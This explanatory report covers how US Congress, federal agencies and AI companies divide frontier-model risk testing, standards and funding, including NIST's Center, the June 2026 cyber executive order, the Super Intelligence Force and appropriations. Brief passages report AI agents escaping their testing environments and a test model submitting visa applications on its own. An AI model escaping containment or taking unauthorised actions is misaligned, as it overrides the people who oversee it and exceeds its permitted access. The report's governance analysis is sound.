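# How Congress, the executive branch and industry share the assessment of AI risk, and who pays for and writes the standards

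## Which bodies assess AI risk, and what powers they hold

AI risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI model could do, how likely that harm is, and whether safeguards would prevent it. It focuses mainly on frontier models, the general-purpose systems that are among the most capable at the time, and on dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. In the United States, Congress, the executive branch and the companies that build the models share this work, and courts occasionally intervene.

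An assessment of AI risk needs a mandate (the legal authority or duty to test), money for staff and computing time, access to the model, and an agreed measure. Testers often need access before release, and may want a version with its safeguards switched off. Without an agreed measure, two laboratories might run the same test differently, and a score would mean little.

Only Congress can provide public money or grant a mandate that outlasts an administration. The president can direct agencies to use the authority and funds they already have. Companies decide who gets access to their models. Government scientists, private standards committees and the companies' own researchers each write parts of the agreed measure of risk, and none of them controls it. The federal office most central to this work is a small unit of the Commerce Department, currently named the Center for Advancing Innovation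 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, or "the Center").

### Standards, evaluations and binding rules

A standard is an agreed, written specification of how to do, measure or document something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and the developer, a government or a third party may run it. A binding rule comes from a law, or from an agency acting under one, and breaking it has legal consequences.

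In November 2026 the government asked for comments on a draft standard for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model for a task, such as making a chemical weapon, compared with attempting it without the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft ("SI" is "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI), and comments are open until February 22, 2027. Once finished, the standard would give testers a common way to set up the comparison, but they would not have to use it.

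FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers DualChem, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. A model's result leads to no action unless someone has decided beforehand what action should follow.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical weapons. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers still choose the tests and set the thresholds. A full testing requirement would also specify which models must be tested, for what and by whom, and what happens when a model does badly. Federal law has no such requirement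 for frontier models.

### What each branch can do

Congress creates a program or office through an authorization, a law that gives it duties and may cap its funding. Congress provides the money an agency may spend through a separate law, an appropriation, normally passed each year. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has both. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, Congress created the office through a 1976 act, which sets out its director's advisory duties, and now appropriates about $8 million a year for it.

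A law authorizing a program does not guarantee its funding, and a program can receive money without one. A 1988 trade act authorizes the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that help small manufacturers, yet the administration asked Congress to cut the partnership's funding from $175 million to nothing for fiscal year 2027. The Center has no authorization of its own, but it receives money through the account that funds NIST's laboratories, and the administration wants to raise its budget to $27 million.

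Congress also oversees agencies through hearings, subpoenas and, for senior posts, confirmation votes. The Senate confirmed Arvind Raman as head of NIST in May 2026, but the Center's director does not need Senate confirmation.

The president acts mainly through executive orders, which can bind agencies but generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without a statute. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can issue "binding operational directives" that civilian federal agencies must obey. By contrast, the June 2026 executive order on models with strong cyber capabilities invites developers to give the government early access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing scheme, but wonders whether officials might still use the review period to win concessions. Presidents can also set up coordinating bodies, such as the task force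 described in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Courts have no regular role in testing AI models and get involved only when somebody sues. One important kind of lawsuit is over access to government records. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can request agency records and sue if the agency withholds them, but the act exempts classified information and confidential business information. Test results on an unreleased model may well fall under one of these exemptions.

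Companies can also challenge whether an agency has the power it is using. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over the Commerce Department's fisheries rules, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute allows instead of deferring to the agency's reading of an unclear passage. An agency that relied on an old, general statute to create a licensing system for AI models would therefore take a serious legal risk. Voluntary guidance is much safer, since it usually imposes nothing that a company could challenge.

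The companies own the models and employ most of the people who know how to test them, so the government has to ask for their cooperation. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the Center test models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary. Agencies also depend on private expertise. For example, a private firm built DualChem, the instrument they are meant to use.

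### NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework

The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Federal law makes NIST responsible for keeping the national standards of measurement, providing ways to measure consistently with them, and keeping them compatible with those of other countries. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company, order it to hand over a model or stop a release.

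NIST's influence depends on how others use its documents. The Defense Department, for instance, writes a NIST publication on information security into its contracts with suppliers that handle sensitive data, so those suppliers must comply with it. For most other firms, compliance is voluntary.

NIST's main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, has a firmer legal basis than the Center does. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law as part of that year's defense bill, Congress directed NIST to work with public and private organizations to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems, and to keep it up to date. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023.

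NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted to use an AI system to decide which patients to see first would begin by making someone responsible for it (govern). It would then work out where the system fits into care and whom a mistake would hurt (map), test how often and for which patients the system errs (measure), and decide whether to fix it, restrict it or drop it (manage). The framework sets no pass mark because NIST left each organization to decide how much risk it will tolerate. This makes the framework usable almost anywhere, but of limited help to someone who wants to know whether a particular frontier model is safe to release.

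The Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 supplement, comes closer to addressing that question and covers risks including chemical and biological weapons. Texas legislators made substantial compliance with the profile part of a possible defense under the state's 2025 AI law.

Congress required NIST to develop an AI risk management framework and listed some of what it should contain, but much of the rest is up to whoever runs the executive branch. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

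NIST also runs the framework and the Center separately. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) divided its AI work between the Center and the Information Technology Laboratory, the much older unit that maintains the framework.

### Why agencies look to private standards first

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies that need a technical standard to use voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write in committees open to interested parties and adopt by broad agreement. An agency may use something else if such a standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

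OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, implements the act. It defines a consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals process, and decisions by general agreement, which need not be unanimous. The circular also encourages agencies to send staff to the committees, where they participate as equals.

The case for this arrangement is mostly practical. Companies know their products, a standard already in use costs less to adopt, and the government avoids maintaining many specifications that would duplicate private ones. The objection is that firms help write the standards that others will later use to judge them. Consensus is also slow, which is a bigger problem for AI than for products such as pipe fittings, because an AI test can go out of date before a committee agrees on it.

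The act and the circular govern what agencies do and give private committees no power over companies. Congress can make an exception to them in any later law. Both also let the government write its own standards where no suitable private one exists. That is roughly the situation in frontier testing, which helps explain why NIST is writing guidance on uplift itself.

### Three names and no statute

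The Center has changed its name twice in three years:

- November 2023: the Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, a date that EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page, also gives.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's main executive order on AI. The institute carries on.
- June 3, 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the date in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.
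- September 29, 2026: Trump signs an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use.
- By October 12, 2026: the office is CAISSI.

The Center's most recent renaming almost certainly took place between September 30 and October 12, probably early in that period. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the new vocabulary came from the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST adopted it quickly, and last edited its old AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), on September 30. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) shows that the Center's new name was in use by October 12.

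The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the 2020 act still uses the term "artificial intelligence".

The institute's name changes did not need a vote in Congress. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the 2025 conversion as the secretary's own plan, under the president's direction. Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's guidelines had always been voluntary.

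The Center works under NIST's general legal powers and spends money that Congress has appropriated to NIST. It has no statute of its own, so an administration could change it without going to Congress. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the Center's duties, which include running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, serving as industry's main point of contact in government, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A future commerce secretary could drop any of these, including the testing.

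The Center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and Raman took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information of a plan to move three senior Center officials to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 8 staff were reporting to the White House, the Center had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research.

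That last point needs qualifying because the uplift draft came out about two weeks later. The Center separately publishes assessments of particular models. The newest one on its news list, from NIST, covers GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. No law requires the Center to publish such assessments.

The work has survived a change of president despite the lack of a statute. The Center tested models jointly with its British counterpart before it was renamed, and worked with it again afterward. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes an interagency group from the Biden years that was still expanding in May 2026. But this continuity has so far depended on successive officials wanting it, which is the main argument for the bills in Congress that would write the Center into law.

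## How the White House and federal agencies divide up model testing

Presidents Biden and Trump both used executive orders to decide which agencies should assess frontier models. Biden relied mainly on the Commerce Department, but in June 2026 Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the central decision of which models are capable enough for the government to see early. The NSA is the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Commerce kept its testing office, the Center, but White House officials have since moved to supervise it more directly.

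### The 2023 order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The Generative AI Profile came out of this work. The order also required NIST to start developing benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology.

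Commerce also had to collect information from developers. To make this binding on private companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and gather information from it. Companies training the largest models had to tell Commerce what they were training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests.

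Until Commerce wrote a more technical definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At that speed, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Developers could use these thresholds to work out before training whether they would have to report. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because a smaller model trained more efficiently may be just as capable.

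The order required companies to report their test results to Commerce, but it did not require them to run tests or give Commerce the power to stop a release because of the results. Critics still thought it went too far, and argued that Congress never meant the Defense Production Act to be used to supervise software. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

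The 2023 order left open which agency would test for which danger. The White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM–25* (2024) settled much of this. It made the AI Safety Institute, as the Center was then called, the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing, and assigned it testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, among others. The NSA would run classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would handle nuclear and radiological risks. The NSA therefore already had a role in testing before Trump returned to office, but a company would normally have dealt with the Commerce Department first.

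### What the June 2026 order gives each agency

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, is mostly about cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a brief for members of Congress, the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. That helps explain why security agencies lead the work, and why the part on frontier models covers cyber capabilities but not biological or chemical ones.

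The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, the part on frontier models, puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult three other officials:

- the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president
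- the president's science adviser
- the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST

These departments must first produce a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also need a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. Commerce is not among those consulted, so NIST has a say in the benchmarking process but is not guaranteed one in setting the threshold. The order does not name the Center.

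The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA director determines. Read strictly, the director determines only the threshold, and a separate provision has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model passes it. The NSA will probably decide both, since it controls the classified measure. Breaking Defense (2026) read the order that way, describing covered models as those the NSA defines.

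The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. For example, a company training a model that has become very good at finding software flaws could ask the government, before training ends, whether the model is likely to count as covered. If so, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The company and the government would then jointly choose "trusted partners", who would get the model before everyone else.

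The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to *other trusted partners*, not from publication as Breaking Defense described, so the public might wait considerably longer. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a company could offer a week and still be within the framework. It could also decline to take part.

The order defines trusted partners only by the purpose of early access, which is to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. The early-access period is therefore partly a head start for defenders. For example, a hospital network whose supplier can scan its software with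 the new model has a chance to repair flaws before attackers get the same model.

But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order sets no public criteria for who gets it. A security firm that is a trusted partner could have a better product than its competitors for weeks.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Agencies therefore can't rely on the section to impose such a requirement, but Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep the powers they already have under other statutes. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026), reads the June order as building on a December 2025 order on federal preemption of state AI laws. Together, the two orders suggest that the administration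 is willing to test models but objects to making companies submit to tests.

The order is vaguer about what happens after a test. It lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify who runs the tests, how long the government may keep the results, or whether Congress sees them. The order gives no official the power to delay a release. If a model did alarmingly well on a test, agencies could warn the company, strengthen their own networks and argue for a smaller group of trusted partners. To stop an unwilling company from releasing the model, they would need to use another law, perhaps the one on export controls, and would probably have to defend that use in court.

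### How the order changed before Trump signed it

Trump nearly signed a version of the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting leading AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Politico published a leaked draft on May 22, and Pompilio (2026) found the signed text nearly identical to it in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

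In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order and found two notable differences, both in section 3. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the consultations.

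The shorter period favors the companies, because a competitor could match a model during a three-month wait. Thirty days is probably enough to run automated cyber tests, but it's a short time to fix the problems they find, especially for a small utility running old software. Some of that work would have to continue after the trusted partners have the model.

Adding Commerce brought in the department with the most experience testing models alongside their developers. The gain was modest because the lead departments must consult Commerce but do not have to follow its advice.

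### The unpublished framework

The departments had 60 days to design the framework, which made the deadline August 1, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The administration declared the framework final in August but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often goes to court over the use of presidential power, has sued over the secrecy.

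Some secrecy makes sense, because a description of the cyber tests could show a foreign government which attacks American officials worry about most, and agreements with developers may contain trade secrets. But the order describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the framework, which is supposed to set out how companies and the government deal with each other. Without seeing the framework, outsiders can't tell which office receives a model, whether the Center takes part in the tests, or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

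A dispute of this kind would normally depend on the Freedom of Information Act. Besides classified and business information, the act exempts internal deliberations, mainly drafts and advice that officials consider before making a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for deliberations doesn't protect documents that set out an agency's final, effective policy. Calling the framework final may therefore have weakened the case for withholding all of it, though a court could still let the government black out large parts.

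Even if Protect Democracy won completely, it would get only the document. The order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so an outside group couldn't use it to make agencies test a particular model or test it properly.

### Who runs the Center

While the security agencies were designing the framework, Commerce and the White House were working out who should direct the Center. The arrangement that led to the dispute dates to about April 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the Center jointly, according to a senior Commerce official in The Information's report, which Reuters summarized. The officials were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

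Also in April, the administration hired a new director for the Center and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on November 8. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, leaving the Center without a permanent director while the framework was being finalized and the White House was deciding how closely to supervise the Center's staff.

Under the October plan, three of the Center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with Commerce had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. A Commerce official gave a somewhat different account, saying that Lutnick, who heads Commerce, had volunteered to share control six months earlier. Both officials spoke anonymously, and Reuters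 couldn't immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

In the November story, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked officials at the Center to report informally to a White House office. The Center may therefore still formally belong entirely to NIST.

Critics of the arrangement worry that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyber and biological risks. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued in the same story for leaving such work to nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. The Center has stopped publishing research, which makes the worry somewhat more credible because people outside the government can't easily notice changes to reports they haven't seen.

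The Center never had much formal independence to lose, however. Its director has no fixed term and serves under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, although the Associated Press called the Center "an independent division" of Commerce. NIST mainly provides distance from the people who negotiate with AI companies. Its scientists work several layers below them, in an agency whose reputation depends on accurate measurement. An official who works directly for those negotiators may feel more pressure to produce a convenient result, even if nobody asks for one.

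There's also a reasonable case for the move. The Center can't order anyone to do anything, so its findings matter only if powerful people pay attention to them. The NSA director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, about the threshold for covered models, but doesn't have to consult Commerce. Staff who work for those two might get the Center's evidence into that decision much more easily than they could through the commerce secretary.

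Supporters also told the Associated Press that being nearer the president could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some evidence for this. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chair reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and it quickly gained money and access to companies. It later became part of a government department and has kept publishing research, which suggests that closeness to political leaders doesn't have to ruin a testing body. But Britain's prime minister at the time had made AI safety a personal priority, while Trump has mostly preferred to let companies police themselves.

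Where the three officials end up could also affect what the public can learn, because Commerce and Kratsios's office have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests and the president's immediate staff do not.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A further body joined these arrangements in October. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) listed three other officials:

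- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the Force
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law
- Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

They report to Trump and to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also to be members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

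The Force has no budget and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its power comes from its members' jobs and their access to the president. Ferguson has the most direct power over companies, because the FTC can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. He had already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments.

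At its first official meeting, on October 15, the Force adopted a charter that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle rapid advances in AI. The period would end on February 12, 2027, if counted from that day. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel drawn mostly from outside the government. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". That is a much wider range of dangers than the June order's classified benchmark covers.

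Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members divided up some work at the meeting. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the September accord, the voluntary safety pact that six AI companies signed at the White House. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). According to the White House, the members didn't discuss new laws or rules.

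The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force can't fine anyone. Ferguson, one of the four officials asking companies to report their mistakes promptly, is also investigating two of those companies, so a company's lawyers might well advise it to report as little as it can. Without him, though, companies would have had much less reason to heed the warning.

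Several of the Force's members and partners already had a part in testing under the June order:

- Cairncross advises the NSA director on the threshold, speaks for the chief of staff in designing the framework, and is one of the two officials due to supervise the Center's senior staff. He now helps to run the working group on the accord too.
- Bessent's department is one of the three that designed the framework.
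- Michael works in the same department as the NSA.
- Clayton had no named role in June, but as director of national intelligence he oversees the work of the intelligence agencies, including the NSA.

This overlap could make coordination easier, because the same few people can compare a classified test result with a company's incident report. It also makes responsibility harder to trace. If the NSA found that a model was dangerous and the company released it anyway, Clayton, Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick could each plausibly argue that someone else was responsible for the next step. The White House has not named the Commerce Secretary to the Force, although Commerce's Center tests models for the widest range of dangers.

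Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the Force to leave much of the detailed work to industry. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen predicts that Clayton will let the six companies in the accord set up a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Clayton knows this arrangement well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees such a body for stockbrokers.

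Nguyen's main concern is who would decide what to measure. On their own, the companies would probably test whether models can improve themselves without human help, how dangerous their cyber, biological and chemical skills are, and how well people can control them. National security officials would also want to know whether a model can work out classified information, and civil society groups whether it leaks personal data. Nguyen wants a national laboratory or a federally funded research center to help the new body set its priorities, and suggests Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Neither is part of Commerce, so this plan would give another institution a say in how to test models.

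The public may learn less about the Force than about the agencies it coordinates. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a Reagan-era task force of senior officials, chaired by the vice president, was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, partly because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. The same reasoning could well apply to the Super Intelligence Force. The science council is covered by a different law, which generally requires advisory committees to hold open meetings and make their documents available. Outsiders may therefore find the council's study of AI risk the easiest part of this work to examine.

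### Who makes each decision

The table compares the 2023 order with the three arrangements that operated together in late 2026. Under all four, the developer normally makes the final decision on whether to release a model.

| Arrangement | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | The president set an interim limit on computing power, which Commerce could revise | The developer | The developer and Commerce | The developer; the government could enforce only the duty to report |
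| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Federal agencies, through a classified process; the order names no single tester | Federal officials, and developers when agencies choose to share | The developer; agencies can protect their own systems and help choose trusted partners |
| The Center's voluntary agreements | No legal threshold; the Center and the developer agree on what to test | The Center, in addition to the developer's own testing | The Center and the developer; publication is optional | The developer; the Center can only advise |
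| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | None announced | No testing role announced; companies are to report incidents | The Force, which reports to the president and chief of staff | Members, through their own agencies, above all the FTC |

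## How public money for standards work is decided and who receives it

Neither the June order nor the Super Intelligence Force came with any money. Congress funds NIST, and through it the Center, in an annual bill that also covers the Justice Department and the main science agencies. The federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025.

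### Fiscal 2026, from request to spending plan

The president makes the first funding proposal. For fiscal 2026, Trump asked for about $833 million for NIST, 28 percent less than the $1,157 million it received the year before. In its submission to Congress, NIST (2025) requested no increases for any program and proposed closing the Manufacturing Extension Partnership. According to MeriTalk, the administration complained that NIST had funded "curricula that advance a radical climate agenda".

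The House and Senate appropriations committees can ignore Trump's request. Each writes its own bill, along with a report in which members explain how they want agencies to use the money. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* recommended $1.28 billion for NIST, and MeriTalk described the House plan as rejecting the cuts. That was true for the agency as a whole but much less true for its laboratories, because about $272 million of the House's laboratory money was for a list of outside research projects. Without those projects, the laboratories would have received $708 million, almost exactly what Trump had requested.

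The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* proposed a higher figure, $1.60 billion. The House committee offered the Center up to $10 million, mainly to compare Chinese and American models, estimate the gap between them, and look for Chinese attempts to exploit American models. The Senate committee offered $6 million and emphasized tests for "large-scale catastrophic harm". It encouraged NIST to build capacity to test the most capable models before release, and directed the agency to publish regular unclassified assessments of advanced models from China and other adversaries.

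Fiscal 2026 began before Congress had finished its appropriations, and a record-long government shutdown followed. Negotiators released a compromise on January 5, 2026, which the House passed by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Trump signed it on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

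The final act gave NIST $1.85 billion. The amounts for AI are in the explanatory statement, where the negotiators set out how agencies should divide the money. It calls for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for the Center. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science organizations, explained that the instructions in the earlier House and Senate reports also still applied unless the negotiators had changed them. NIST therefore had one small budget to cover both committees' requests for the Center.

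The $1.85 billion overstates how much money NIST has for itself, because it includes $663 million in earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects, often at universities in their own states. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's advisory committee, separates the earmarks from the rest. Without them, the agency received $1,184 million, only 2 percent more than in 2025, and the money for its own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million.

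The next document is the agency's spending plan, which appropriators required within 45 days of enactment, or by March 9, 2026. Gates and Szakal's slides, dated June 16, list NIST's plan as still under review in the executive branch. If the slides were current, the plan was more than three months late, and the committees were working on the 2027 bills without knowing exactly how NIST meant to use its 2026 money.

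### What "up to" and "no less than" allow

"No less than" means NIST should spend at least $55 million on AI, and it may spend more if it can find the money elsewhere in its laboratory budget. "Up to" means NIST can give the Center any amount up to $10 million, or in principle nothing. If NIST spent $58 million on AI and gave $4 million of that to the Center, it would have followed both instructions, but the Center would have less than half of what most people think Congress gave it.

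The two phrases are easy to confuse. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as providing "up to $55 million" for NIST's AI work. Under that wording, NIST could have spent nothing on AI.

Neither phrase is as binding as a number in the act itself. *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) concerned the Indian Health Service's decision to close a program for disabled children that congressional committees had repeatedly endorsed in their reports. The Supreme Court held that an agency may generally decide how to divide a lump sum from Congress, and that committee reports don't create legal duties. The 2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect as the statement of a House–Senate conference committee. This is the usual formula, and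 it doesn't make every figure in the statement law.

In practice agencies usually obey the committees anyway, because the same committees will write next year's budget. The 2026 bill also required agencies to get the committees' approval before cutting or redirecting money for listed programs, according to Federal Budget IQ. An outside group that thought NIST was underfunding the Center would have little chance in court and would do better to complain to an appropriator.

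### Where fiscal 2027 stands

For fiscal 2027 the administration again proposed a much smaller NIST, but this time it proposed a larger Center. The table gives the figures since the Center's first full year.

| Fiscal year | NIST total | Of which earmarks | The Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1,460 million | $303 million | $10 million |
| 2025 | $1,157 million | None | $10 million |
| 2026 | $1,847 million | $663 million | Up to $10 million |
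| 2027 (president's request) | $854 million | None | $27 million |

According to the House Science Committee's briefing paper, about $11 million of the proposed increase for the Center would go to evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That aim is political as well as technical, and the Center would presumably have to work out how to measure it.

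Gates and Szakal's slides give slightly different numbers, with the Center's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million. The difference probably comes from a $1 million adjustment for existing costs. The planned $17 million increase already includes that adjustment, so adding the full increase to a starting figure of $10 million gives $27 million. The slides seem to start from $11 million, which would count the adjustment twice.

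NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed cuts to other parts of the agency. Quantum science would fall from $90 million to $62 million and biotechnology from $57 million to $38 million, while fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, would lose $53 million. These cuts could hurt the Center indirectly, because testing whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen takes biologists as well as computer scientists, and a small office can borrow experts from elsewhere in NIST only if NIST still employs them.

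The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28, according to *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion and keep the manufacturing partnership. As in the previous year, laboratory funding would be tight despite that total. The laboratories would get $725 million, slightly less than the president requested, while earmarks in the same account would take $275 million. In mid-June NIST still listed the separate House and Senate bills as in progress.

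Congress then put off the decision. On September 1 it passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps agencies at existing funding (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It expires on December 11. Neither chamber had finished the annual bills by November 30, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senators expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House reportedly suggested March 31.

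Under a stopgap spending bill, the Center would normally continue at about $10 million a year. Congress can write exceptions into such a bill, and the White House has asked for several, including money for missile defense and fighting wildfires. Without an exception for the Center, the 34 proposed new AI posts will have to wait. If the extra money arrived only in April, NIST would have six months of the fiscal year left to recruit people whom AI companies also want.

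### How large the Center should be

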